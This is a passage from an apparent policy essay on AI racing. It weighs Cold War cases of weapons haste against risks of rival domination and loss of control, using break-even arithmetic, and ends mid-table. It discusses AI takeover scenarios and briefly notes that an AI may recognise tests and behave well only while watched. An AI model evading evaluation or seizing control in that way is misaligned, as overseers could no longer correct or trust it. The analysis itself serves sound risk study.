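During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would pull ahead in nuclear weapons, and each sometimes dropped precautions to save time. Only some of the resulting harm supports the objection that racing defeats its own purpose. Haste was self-defeating if it delayed a weapon or made it unreliable, because the country then had less protection from its rival than the hurry was meant to provide. If the country got a working weapon on time but injured its own citizens, haste had achieved its purpose, though one could still object that the harm was far out of proportion to the benefit.

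### The R-16 explosion

The clearest case of haste causing delay is the explosion of a Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-16, in October 1960. The R-16 was expected to make Soviet nuclear forces much quicker to fire. Its designer, Mikhail Yangel, and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, wanted to give the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev a successful first launch by 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, Yangel sent the first rocket to the test range at Baikonur in September with many technical problems unsolved. There was no military need to rush. Air & Space Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) cites the rocket designer Boris Chertok, who wrote that work on the R-16 was ahead of schedule.

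Crews fuelled the rocket on 23 October. Everyone not needed for the launch should then have left, but about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and Yangel. The officers responsible for safety felt unable to give orders to their own commander. The rocket was already leaking fuel when a faulty control panel burst the wrong set of seals, after which it could stay fuelled for only two days. The engineers had no procedure for draining it, and the corrosive propellant would have made it unusable for another attempt. General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the range, later said his team proposed draining it anyway but their superiors refused. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that nobody would have time for such things in a nuclear war. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* also blames him for refusing to drain and repair the rocket.

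The next day, technicians worked on the fuelled rocket and ran several tests at once to save time. Nedelin, whom the Kremlin had phoned to ask when the missile would fly, sat on a chair less than 20 metres away. A switch that started the rocket's systems in sequence was in the wrong position after a test. When someone reset it, it passed through the setting that started the second-stage engine. The crew had already connected the batteries and opened the seals, so the engine fired, and its flame burned through the full tank directly below.

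About 250 people were near the rocket. Officials counted 74 dead on the pad, another 16 later died of their injuries, and searchers found two more bodies outside the site, for a total of 92. The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150 deaths. The Soviet press reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the public did not learn the truth until 1989.

The official commission blamed a flaw in the control system and managers who were too sure that the rocket was safe. It found that the fire would not have happened if the crew had reset the switch before turning on the power. The commission hoped to repair the pad and resume testing in November. But according to the encyclopedia article *Nedelin catastrophe*, the programme resumed in January 1961, and the R-16 first flew successfully on 2 February.

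Draining the rocket would have meant losing one missile and probably missing the anniversary. The explosion destroyed the missile and the launch pad, killed Nedelin, the chief designer of the control system and two of Yangel's deputies, and set the programme back about three months, so the anniversary was missed anyway. The shortcut was strictly self-defeating, because it lost more time than it could have saved. But the Soviet Union soon recovered. It deployed the R-16 and put some of the missiles in silos from 1963, so the delay did little lasting damage to its security.

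### Two missile submarines

The Soviet nuclear submarine K-19, which carried three ballistic missiles, entered service on 12 November 1960. Three days later the American nuclear submarine USS George Washington went to sea with sixteen Polaris ballistic missiles. Both submarines were new, and each had a hidden defect.

On 4 July 1961, during an exercise in the North Atlantic, coolant began to leak from one of the two reactors on the Soviet submarine K-19. The reactor shut down, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6 or 7 per cent as much as before. Without cooling, that is enough to melt the fuel. Alimov (2003), in *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines*, writes that K-19 had no built-in emergency system for cooling this part of the reactor. Some accounts say the builders left it out because fitting it would have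 delayed the submarine, while another says they installed one and it failed. The leak may have resulted from damage in an earlier pressure test, when broken gauges allowed the pressure to reach about twice the design limit. The captain reportedly did not tell his superiors, so nobody made the repairs.

The crew improvised a cooling system from the drinking-water supply and pipes taken from other equipment. Teams of three welded it in the reactor compartment, working for five to ten minutes at a time in gas masks and raincoats. They stopped the fuel from overheating further, but eight of them died of radiation sickness. The navy towed K-19 home, replaced the reactor compartment and kept the submarine in service until 1990.

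Haste disabled the first Soviet nuclear missile submarine within eight months if its builders did leave out emergency cooling to save time, but bad workmanship may be a better explanation if they fitted a system that failed. The American navy also hurried, and no Western nuclear vessel is known to have lost its coolant this way, although navies on both sides have kept many accidents secret. Haste was probably more dangerous in a fleet where a captain could hide a botched test.

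The defect in the American submarines was in their warheads. Polaris was originally due in 1963, with full capability by 1965. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the defence secretary wanted the first warheads by October 1960, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*. Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, had promised a warhead much lighter than any it had yet built. Then, in the autumn of 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests and did not resume them until 1961.

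The suspension left Livermore with a safety problem. A nuclear warhead contains ordinary explosive, which sets off the nuclear reaction by compressing a core of uranium or plutonium. A warhead is "one-point safe" if detonating this explosive at a single point, as a dropped missile or a stray bullet might, cannot cause a nuclear explosion. Livermore had not made the Polaris warhead, the W47, one-point safe by design before the tests stopped, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) explain in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing*. Without tests it could not develop a new design, so it added a mechanical device to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion.

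The device corroded, and in many of the warheads that inspectors sampled, it would no longer move fully into the armed position. Miller and colleagues write that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds, and that the number was growing as the warheads aged. Livermore eventually replaced the primary, the part of the warhead that starts the explosion, with one that was one-point safe by design, and tested the new version.

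The programme had therefore met its deadline with a weapon that would often have failed. It is harder to say whether this made the United States less safe than waiting would have. A navy with some working warheads in 1961 was arguably better off than one with none until 1963. The duds could also deter an enemy who did not know about them. Mello (1995), in *No Serious Problems*, a review for a group critical of the weapons laboratories, argues that deterrence requires only that an attacker think the weapons might explode. But if deterrence had failed, American leaders would have been relying on missiles that often would not have worked. In May 1962 a submarine fired a Polaris missile and its warhead exploded about 1,000 miles away, but this test could not have settled how reliable the warheads were, because a single test would succeed half the time even if half of them were duds.

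Miller and colleagues, who were arguing for continued nuclear testing, blamed the moratorium for the W47's trouble. Ray Kidder, a senior physicist at the same laboratory, reached a different conclusion that year in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons during a Low-Threshold or Comprehensive Test Ban*. He reviewed 14 weapon designs that advocates of testing had cited as evidence. As Mello summarises him, nine of them had developed their problems in the 1960s because of a rush to build weapons during the moratorium, which left a stockpile that was "very poorly tested by today's standards". Another Livermore paper, *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, also concludes that the W47 was not adequately tested before it entered service.

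These explanations are compatible. The moratorium ruled out the tests, and the deadline led the American government to deploy the warhead without them. An advocate of racing could fairly blame arms control for the W47's problems, but the government could also have delayed deployment when it agreed to stop testing.

The Polaris missile, which carried the W47, was developed under the same deadline, but engineers were able to learn from its failures before it went to sea. Lyle, reporting for the American defence department's news service, quotes an official who said that only five of the first 17 Polaris flights went as planned. Engineers could not learn about the warhead's safety device in the same way, because corrosion took time to appear and the moratorium ruled out trying a safer design.

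### Plutonium and fallout

Other hurried programmes delivered what their governments wanted and did most of their damage to people living nearby.

After the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of building a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. The plutonium came from Mayak, a secret complex in the southern Urals, whose first reactor started in June 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. To extract plutonium, workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid, which left huge quantities of radioactive liquid. Mayak could not store it all, and between 1949 and 1956 it poured about 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream used for drinking, watering their animals and fishing. Nearly all the radioactivity went into the river in 1950 and 1951. About 28,000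 people lived along its banks, and the authorities eventually moved about 7,500 of them away. Later medical studies found more leukaemia and other cancers among villagers who had received higher doses.

Mayak kept its most radioactive waste in steel tanks that needed constant cooling. The cooling of one tank failed, the waste inside dried out, and on 29 September 1957 it exploded. The chemical explosion scattered radioactive material across thousands of square kilometres, and the authorities moved more than 10,000 people away over the next two years. The Soviet government did not admit what had happened until 1989.

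The dumping is easier to blame on haste than the explosion is. Planners wanted plutonium at once and did not wait for adequate storage. By the time of the explosion in 1957, however, the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for eight years, and a neglected cooling system could have failed even in a programme with no deadline. Neither the dumping nor the explosion stopped production. Mayak supplied the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb within four years of Hiroshima and went on making more, so the programme succeeded if the standard is protecting the state from an American attack.

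The United States also exposed its own citizens to radiation. It had held its first postwar tests on Pacific islands, but after the Korean War began in 1950 it wanted a site closer to its laboratories, where it could test sooner and more cheaply. It chose Nevada, and exploded about 100 bombs above ground there between 1951 and 1962. Wind carried radioactive iodine over much of the country. The iodine settled on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. Iodine collects in the thyroid, and children's thyroids are especially sensitive to radiation.

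Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer over the lifetimes of the people exposed, with an uncertainty range of 11,300 to 212,000. Doctors can usually treat this cancer successfully, so the number of deaths would be far smaller. Nobody can tell which patients the tests made ill, because thyroid cancer also occurs without fallout.

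Congress dealt with this uncertainty in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which pays people who lived in certain places at certain times and later developed a listed disease, without requiring them to prove what caused it. The law lapsed in June 2024, but Congress renewed and widened it in July 2025. Eligible people who lived downwind of the tests can now receive $100,000 each, twice the earlier amount, and the law at last covers people in New Mexico, where the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in 1945. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply.

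Much of this harm would also fail the necessity condition. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days. If dairies had turned contaminated milk into powder or cheese and stored it for two months, less than 1 per cent of the radioactive iodine would have been left. That would have cost money and alarmed the public, but it would not have delayed any weapons. Engineers first contained a nuclear explosion underground in 1957, which gave the United States another way to test. After a 1963 treaty banned atmospheric tests, the laboratories went on developing and checking weapons underground for decades.

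Whether fallout made the tests self-defeating depends partly on what they were meant to prevent. The tests helped deter a Soviet attack, but if the aim was to protect Americans from all nuclear weapons, including their own country's, the fallout caused some of the harm the government was trying to prevent. Even then, an attack on American cities would have killed many millions, so tests that made one even slightly less likely could still have reduced the total danger.

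### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project was as rushed as any of these programmes, yet its scientists made time to check whether a bomb might destroy the world. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion would make nitrogen in the air undergo fusion. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air enough to continue the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found this very unlikely, and others continued to work on the question before the first test in July 1945.

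Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret report (LA-602) dated August 1946.

1. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if it releases energy faster than the hot air loses it.
2. Hot air loses energy mainly by giving off radiation, at a rate that physicists could calculate.
3. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the calculation assumed a rate near the highest that seemed physically possible.
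4. Even at that rate, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature considered.
5. So the reaction would die out.

Despite this result, the three physicists recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

This shows that people in an emergency can keep a precaution against the worst outcome, but not that they will keep one that delays the work. A few theorists did the calculation while everyone else carried on building the bomb, so nobody had to choose between the calculation and the deadline. We also don't know what the project's leaders would have done if the answer had been unclear while they still believed that Germany might get the bomb first.

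Such calculations can go wrong. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about six megatons, but it produced fifteen, because they had assumed that one form of the lithium in its fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. LA-602 was more robust because it used worst-case assumptions about the reaction that was poorly understood, whereas Castle Bravo's designers had relied on their best guess.

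### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The harms from these programmes were mostly local, and the countries responsible survived them. The Soviet Union could rebuild a launch pad, and the United States could replace a faulty primary. People who lost control of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt. The Cold War record cannot show that rushing AI would end in catastrophe, but it also gives little reason to be confident that it wouldn't, because recovery was possible in every Cold War case.

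K-19 may have come closest to a wider disaster. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize* (2006) quotes the former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who thought the United States could have mistaken an explosion on board for an attack and started a third world war. Alimov mentions a fear at the time that the reactor would explode with several times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A submarine reactor that has lost its coolant cannot do that, though it can melt or burst and spread radioactive material. A burst reactor would have looked much less like a missile launch than Gorbachev suggests, and he was arguing that the crew deserved a Nobel Prize.

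The W47 is the closest parallel to a misaligned AI system. Its designers were fully confident in it, and the fault appeared only after the navy had come to depend on it. Miller and colleagues deny that any weapon can be "thoroughly tested", since the laboratories usually exploded each design fewer than ten times and could not try every condition. AI developers have a great advantage here, because they can run a model millions of times at little cost. But a capable AI system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, which a corroded part cannot do. A misaligned AI could also act against the people who built it, whereas a dud warhead does nothing.

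All these cases also come from a list of known failures, which omits hurried programmes that harmed nobody. The Manhattan Project and the Polaris missile both succeeded quickly. Measuring how much danger haste adds would require comparing hurried programmes with slower ones of the same kind, and American warheads allow a rough comparison. Miller and colleagues count 15 designs, about a third of those deployed after 1958, that needed further nuclear tests to identify or resolve a problem. Nine of the 14 cases that Kidder reviewed came from the rush around the moratorium. The other five arose in the 1980s without such a rush, though Mello blames inadequate testing for those as well. This suggests that skipping tests is the main danger and that a deadline is one common reason for skipping them. Mello also cites a study of about 300 problems found in the American stockpile over thirty years,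 fewer than a tenth of which would have seriously reduced a weapon's chance of working as designed.

Secrecy distorts the record in the opposite direction. The Soviet government hid the R-16 explosion, the K-19 accident and the Mayak disaster for about three decades each, and other accidents may still be hidden.

Defenders of these programmes say that deterrence justified the harm. Watson's *The Strategic Missile Submarine Force and APL's Role in Its Development* calls the American missile submarine programme one of the most successful in the country's history and the cornerstone of its nuclear deterrent. Many Russians credit the Soviet bomb with preventing an American attack. If nuclear weapons prevented a war between the superpowers, they may have saved more lives than Mayak and the Nevada tests took.

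But that is a reason to have the weapons, and racing is justified only if there is a reason to get them sooner. Rushing Polaris gave the United States a submarine deterrent between late 1960 and 1963, but many of its warheads may not have worked for part of that time, and American bombers and land-based missiles could already have devastated the Soviet Union. Rushing the R-16 would have achieved a launch in time for a holiday. The Soviet Union had a stronger case for hurrying its first bomb, because the United States had nuclear weapons and it had none until 1949. An advocate of racing to superintelligence would say that the United States could soon be in the same position, with nothing to counter a Chinese superintelligence. If so, arriving even a year late could matter far more than it would have for Polaris, and the country might have reason to accept harms like those at Mayak. But it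 would still have no reason to accept a risk of losing control that was as large and as permanent as the danger from China.

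## How should rival domination be weighed against loss of control?

A race that makes loss of control more likely could still be worth running if it made rival domination much less likely. To compare the two changes, a government has to judge how bad each catastrophe would be as well as how likely.

### The break-even ratio

Let *D* be the badness of rival domination and *L* the badness of loss of control, whichever country's laboratory it starts in. The expected harm of a policy is the chance of each catastrophe times its badness, added together. Racing lowers expected harm only if

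*D* × (fall in the chance of domination) > *L* × (rise in the chance of loss of control).

Put another way, *L*/*D* must be smaller than the fall divided by the rise, which is the break-even ratio.

Suppose racing cuts the chance of rival domination from 30 to 10 per cent and raises the chance of loss of control from 5 to 15 per cent. The fall is 20 percentage points and the rise is 10, so racing reduces expected harm only if loss of control is less than twice as bad as domination. The table shows the expected harm when *D*, the harm from domination, is set to 100. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

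| Policy | If *L* = 100 | If *L* = 200 | If *L* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| Race | 25 | 40 | 55 |

In this example racing always reduces the total chance of catastrophe, from 35 to 25 per cent. It still does more harm than good if loss of control is three times as bad as domination. (Enmity, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, is the same comparison upside down, *D*/*L*.)

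Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them drive the answer.

| Change to the example | Fall in domination (points) | Rise in loss of control (points) | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Domination falls only to 25% | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Domination falls from 12% to 4% | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Loss of control rises only to 7% | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Loss of control rises to 25% | 20 | 20 | 1 |
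| Loss of control rises from 25% to 35% | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Domination stays at 30% | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the two catastrophes are equally bad and racing adds ten percentage points to the risk of loss of control. Racing is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of rival domination from 30 to 10 per cent, but not if it cuts it from 12 to 4 per cent, although both are reductions of two-thirds. An advocate who promises to cut the risk by two-thirds therefore has to say how large it was to begin with. The starting risk of loss of control makes no difference. If racing adds ten points, the break-even ratio is the same whether a country starts at 5 per cent or 25 per cent.

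If racing doesn't lower the chance of domination at all, as might happen if the rival matches every American step or steals the results, it fails at any ratio. However terrible Chinese rule would be, it can't justify racing that does nothing to prevent it. If racing lowered both risks, it would be worthwhile at any ratio. Otherwise, its expected benefit must at least equal the expected harm it adds, and the proportionality condition sets a higher bar when bystanders bear much of the added risk.

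### Is lasting tyranny as bad as extinction?

Several writers on existential risk think that other outcomes could be as bad as human extinction. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His list includes both a superintelligence with badly chosen goals and a repressive world government, which he thought a small group might set up if it controlled the first superintelligence.

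But Bostrom did not put every tyranny in that class. He called a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years an "endurable" disaster, extremely horrible but one from which humanity could recover. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar distinction in his book *The Precipice* (2020), in passages that appear in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. For Ord, a dystopia is an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all of humanity's chances of a worthy future, even if the dystopia itself eventually ends. If those chances are still open when it ends, it counts as a dark age instead.

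The economist Bryan Caplan has looked at why earlier totalitarian governments did not last. Some lost wars, and others softened when the dictator died, as the Soviet Union did under Khrushchev, because the successors had seen that people lived better elsewhere. In a 2005 post for Econlib, Caplan wrote that such governments have to let future leaders learn from the outside world to keep up with freer countries, but what those leaders learn weakens their faith in the system. A single world government would avoid this dilemma because there would be no outside world.

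AI might solve the problem of succession too. *Stable totalitarianism*, by the ethical careers adviser 80,000 Hours, describes a dictator who leaves an AI in charge of the army and the police, with orders to pursue his goals after his death. 80,000 Hours gives a chance of less than 1 per cent that a totalitarian regime lasting millennia will arise in roughly the next century. In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Both figures are guesses. Caplan made his long before today's AI, and 80,000 Hours got its figure by multiplying several uncertain numbers, including a 5 per cent chance that a dictator with the necessary technology would succeed if he tried.

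An advocate of racing who says that rival domination would be as bad as extinction must therefore mean permanent domination, and must use its probability rather than that of domination in general. In the example where domination has a 30 per cent chance without a race, if one case in ten would be permanent and as bad as loss of control, and the other nine would be temporary and a tenth as bad, then domination is on average only 19 per cent as bad as loss of control. *L* is then more than five times *D*, well above the break-even ratio of 2, so racing fails easily. If half the cases would be permanent, *L* is about 1.8 times *D* and racing just passes.

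Loss of control could also vary in severity. Engineers might recover from a runaway system by cutting its power after a week, and even a superintelligence might leave people alive without leaving them in charge. But a ruling superintelligence would not grow old or need an heir. A human tyranny could be nearly as permanent only if it handed most of its work to AI, which would put it at some risk of losing control itself.

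### Whose lives count?

Bostrom and Ord judge a catastrophe largely by the future it destroys. Extinction and permanent tyranny both destroy nearly all of it, so on their view *L* and *D* are close. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will see a wider gap, because extinction would kill all of them, but most people survive even a murderous government. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years.

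Concern for the distant future therefore supports racing more strongly than concern for the living does, provided the tyranny would be permanent. If it would last only fifty years, concern for the living supports racing more strongly, because fifty years of oppression would be terrible for the people who lived through it but a tiny part of a future that might last millions of years.

*Democratising Risk* objects to measuring catastrophe by lost value, because doing so ties the study of existential risk to one group's idea of what is valuable. The objection applies to any value of *L*/*D*. A government that chose a ratio would be choosing for people with very different views about freedom, suffering and future generations.

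Those people also live in different countries. A Brazilian might think that American supremacy would be half as bad as Chinese supremacy. If the race in the example only replaced a Chinese victory with an American one, she would gain half as much from it as someone who saw no harm in American supremacy. She would bear the same extra risk from an uncontrolled superintelligence, so her break-even ratio would be 1 instead of 2. Someone in China who feared American rule as much as Americans fear Chinese rule would gain nothing.

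### Could a human ruler be worse than a machine?

Suffering can continue under a tyranny, whereas extinction ends it. 80,000 Hours thinks leaving millions or billions of people in a terrible situation, with very little hope of escape, could be as bad as extinction or worse. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking the world would be better off if an AI seized power than if a person did.

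Davidson first argues that evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, while developers train AI systems to be helpful and honest and can watch them much more closely than society watches a child. A person who tried to take over the world would also probably be unusually ruthless, and might torture enemies out of revenge or sadism. An AI with strange goals would have no reason to do that.

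He also gives reasons to doubt this. If an AI seized power, its training would have failed in at least one important respect, so the good behaviour of ordinary models is weaker evidence of how it would behave. Future developers may spend far more effort training AI to finish tasks than training it to be kind, and the resulting AI might have drives that leave the future almost worthless by human standards. We know roughly what people want, including most bad people, but much less about what a future AI would want.

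The last of these doubts seems to me the hardest to answer. A dictator usually needs some people alive and may care about children, friends or admirers, so most of his possible aims leave room for human life. We have no such assurance about an AI with unknown goals. But Davidson's argument shows that *D* could exceed *L*, especially if the ruler were cruel and could never be removed. The argument also applies to human rulers in general, so it gives no reason to fear only foreign ones.

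### Tyranny after victory

A country could win the race, keep its AI under control and still end up with a tyranny of its own. Katzke and Futerman pointed out that whoever commands a superintelligence that can defeat a foreign army can also defeat domestic opponents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked AI experts which three kinds of AI risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030, and 23.5 per cent included the centralisation of power. Only weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 per cent, came higher.

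The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies, including the United States. The median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of these democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advances rapidly. An authoritarian government is much less extreme than a permanent totalitarian one, but it is a likely first step towards it.

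People outside the United States have a further reason for concern. Robert Wright, in his newsletter Nonzero, sets aside the dangers of haste and asks whether American dominance would be good for the world. He writes that the United States has repeatedly broken the United Nations Charter since 1979, including by invading Grenada, Panama and Iraq, while China has not launched an assault on another country since it invaded Vietnam that year. This record is only weak evidence of how either country would use overwhelming power, because for much of that time China could not easily have fought far from home. How a government treats its own citizens is also evidence. An advocate of racing can fairly argue that elections, courts and a free press make a lasting tyranny less likely in the United States than in a one-party state.

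A lasting American tyranny is less likely but still possible, so the comparison should include how much the race changes its probability. Suppose the race in the example also raises that probability by five points, and that such a tyranny would be as bad as rival domination. The race then lowers the total chance of tyranny by 15 points instead of 20, and the break-even ratio drops from 2 to 1.5.

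Caplan's work gives another reason to worry about a decisive victory. If rival states help to bring down totalitarian governments, a victor that overpowers all its rivals removes a safeguard against its own corruption. Caplan himself worried more about the remedies for catastrophe, warning that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become an excuse for a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. This risk counts against any plan to prevent loss of control by giving one world authority power over all AI, though an agreement between independent states would not carry the same risk.

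### "Better dead than Red"

During the Cold War, some anti-communists used the slogan "Better dead than Red" to say they would risk nuclear war rather than lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) invokes the slogan when warning about double-digit risks of losing control, and describes several powers taking such risks as "global Russian roulette". If the United States and China each ran an independent risk of 15 per cent, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 28 per cent.

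Taken literally, the slogan means that death is better than life under communism, which makes *D* greater than *L*. Few people who lived under communism seem to have agreed, since hundreds of millions of them carried on with their lives. But they could hope that the system would soften or fall, and a permanent tyranny would take away that hope.

But someone can accept a large risk without believing the slogan. A person who thinks loss of control is five times as bad as domination could still accept a 20 per cent risk of losing control if domination were otherwise certain and racing were sure to prevent it. If racing lowers the chance of domination by only 20 points, they should accept at most four extra points of risk. So officials can reasonably tolerate double-digit risks, but only if they have good grounds for thinking that defeat is very likely without a race and much less likely with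 one, which fear of defeat makes it easy to assume without checking.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay near a much stricter limit. They report that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. If racing lowered the chance of domination by 20 percentage points, the break-even formula would support that limit only if loss of control were about 67,000 times as bad as domination. Few people who fear a permanent tyranny would accept such a ratio. The limit is easier to defend if governments can reduce the danger from each other more safely, because they would then have little to gain from racing.

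### What do experts estimate?

The largest set of expert estimates comes from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

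If three equally credible experts put the risk at 1, 5 and 60 per cent, the median is 5 per cent but the mean is 22. The mean is the better figure for expected harm because it gives the highest estimate some weight, though someone who thinks the most worried researchers are mistaken would prefer the median. The survey's respondents may also have been unrepresentative, or may not have thought hard about the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the organisers framed the survey.

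Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton and 20 per cent for Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, but more than 80 per cent for Dan Hendrycks and more than 95 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence. It cautions that many of these people give no time limit and mean different things by catastrophe. Dario Amodei, for example, put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A terrorist's engineered virus or a war fought with AI would fit that description as well as loss of control would. The wording of the 2023 survey has a similar problem, because a permanent dictatorship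 built on AI might count as severe disempowerment. Anyone who used the survey answers as the chance of loss of control could then count the same dictatorship as both rival domination and loss of control.

AI systems give more uniform answers. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 per cent of their estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, with a median of 10. He thinks the estimates probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts. An official who consulted a chatbot could easily get the false impression that human experts have reached a consensus.

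A greater difficulty is that nearly all these figures are levels of risk, while the break-even formula needs the change in risk that a race would cause. A Forecasting Research Institute survey comes closest to supplying it. The survey asked for the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

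If a race moved the world from the slow scenario to the rapid one, and if every catastrophe the experts had in mind were a loss of control, the chance of losing control would rise by eight percentage points. To be worthwhile, racing would then have to lower the chance of rival domination by more than eight points if the two outcomes were equally bad, or by more than 16 if loss of control were twice as bad. The first assumption is doubtful because a race might bring powerful AI forward by only a year or two, and the second because some of the catastrophes would involve misuse or war. The experts were also comparing different speeds of progress, not different levels of care.

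There is less evidence about rival domination. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, examines Amodei's claim that Chinese developers with a lead in AI could "militarily dominate democracies". He objects that a country may have the best model but fall short in factories, energy or drones, and that its lead may vanish with the next release. He also notes that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet expects it to stay obedient in Chinese hands. A Chinese lead would have to be large enough, last long enough and leave China in control of its AI to end in domination, and Chinese leaders would have to want to dominate others. If each of these four conditions had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of domination would be only about 24 per cent, even if China were certain to take the lead.

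80,000 Hours puts the risk of lasting totalitarianism at less than 1 per cent. Even if a race removed all of that risk, the eight-point rise in the risk of losing control would be justified only if permanent tyranny were more than eight times as bad as loss of control. But an advocate of racing would have some grounds for rejecting this comparison. The 80,000 Hours estimate covers many possible futures, including ones in which AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, whereas the emergency case assumes that somebody will gain one.

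### Deciding when the odds are uncertain

A government can still make a decision when it is uncertain about a probability. If a race is equally likely to add two or 18 percentage points to the risk of losing control, the government can use the average, ten. This doesn't work when nobody can agree on what to average. Suppose experts agree only that racing would lower the chance of domination by between 5 and 20 points and raise the chance of loss of control by between 2 and 20. The break-even ratio could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 10. People who think loss of control is more than ten times as bad as domination should oppose the race whatever the true figures are, but the calculation doesn't settle the question for people who think the two are about equally bad.

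*Democratising Risk* considers expected-value methods hard to justify under this kind of uncertainty. One alternative is to choose the course that leaves the most room to correct a mistake. This favours caution, because a government that holds back can speed up later, but nobody can regain control of a superintelligence that has escaped. The case for caution is weaker, though, if a country that falls too far behind a rival may also be unable to catch up. A government can rely on speeding up later only if it would notice a dangerous Chinese advance in time to respond.

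Better evidence would help more than a better rule for weighing the two risks. A useful survey would ask each expert to estimate the chances of rival domination and of loss of control, both if the United States races and if it does not. It would also distinguish permanent domination from temporary domination. The two estimates for domination would be especially valuable because, if they were the same, racing would not reduce that risk and the case for it would fail, however much anyone feared the rival.

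## Does the objection hold if the rival will race anyway?

Advocates of racing can accept that a race is dangerous and still say that their country has no choice. They argue that if China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, American restraint would only let China win.

Aschenbrenner doubts that any treaty could hold once superintelligence is close, because either side could break out of it with an intelligence explosion. In a 2026 social media post quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Hunter Ash contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its ability to retaliate keeps its enemy cautious. In Ash's view, building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

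Whether this reply succeeds depends on which strategic game the countries are playing, and that depends on how each ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or its rival races alone.

### Three games

In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China. Higher numbers are better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

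| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice. Racing is self-defeating only for the two countries jointly, as confessing was for Parfit's prisoners. Each country gets 2 if both race, but would get 3 if both held back.

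A trust dilemma differs in one respect: each country prefers mutual restraint to racing alone.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
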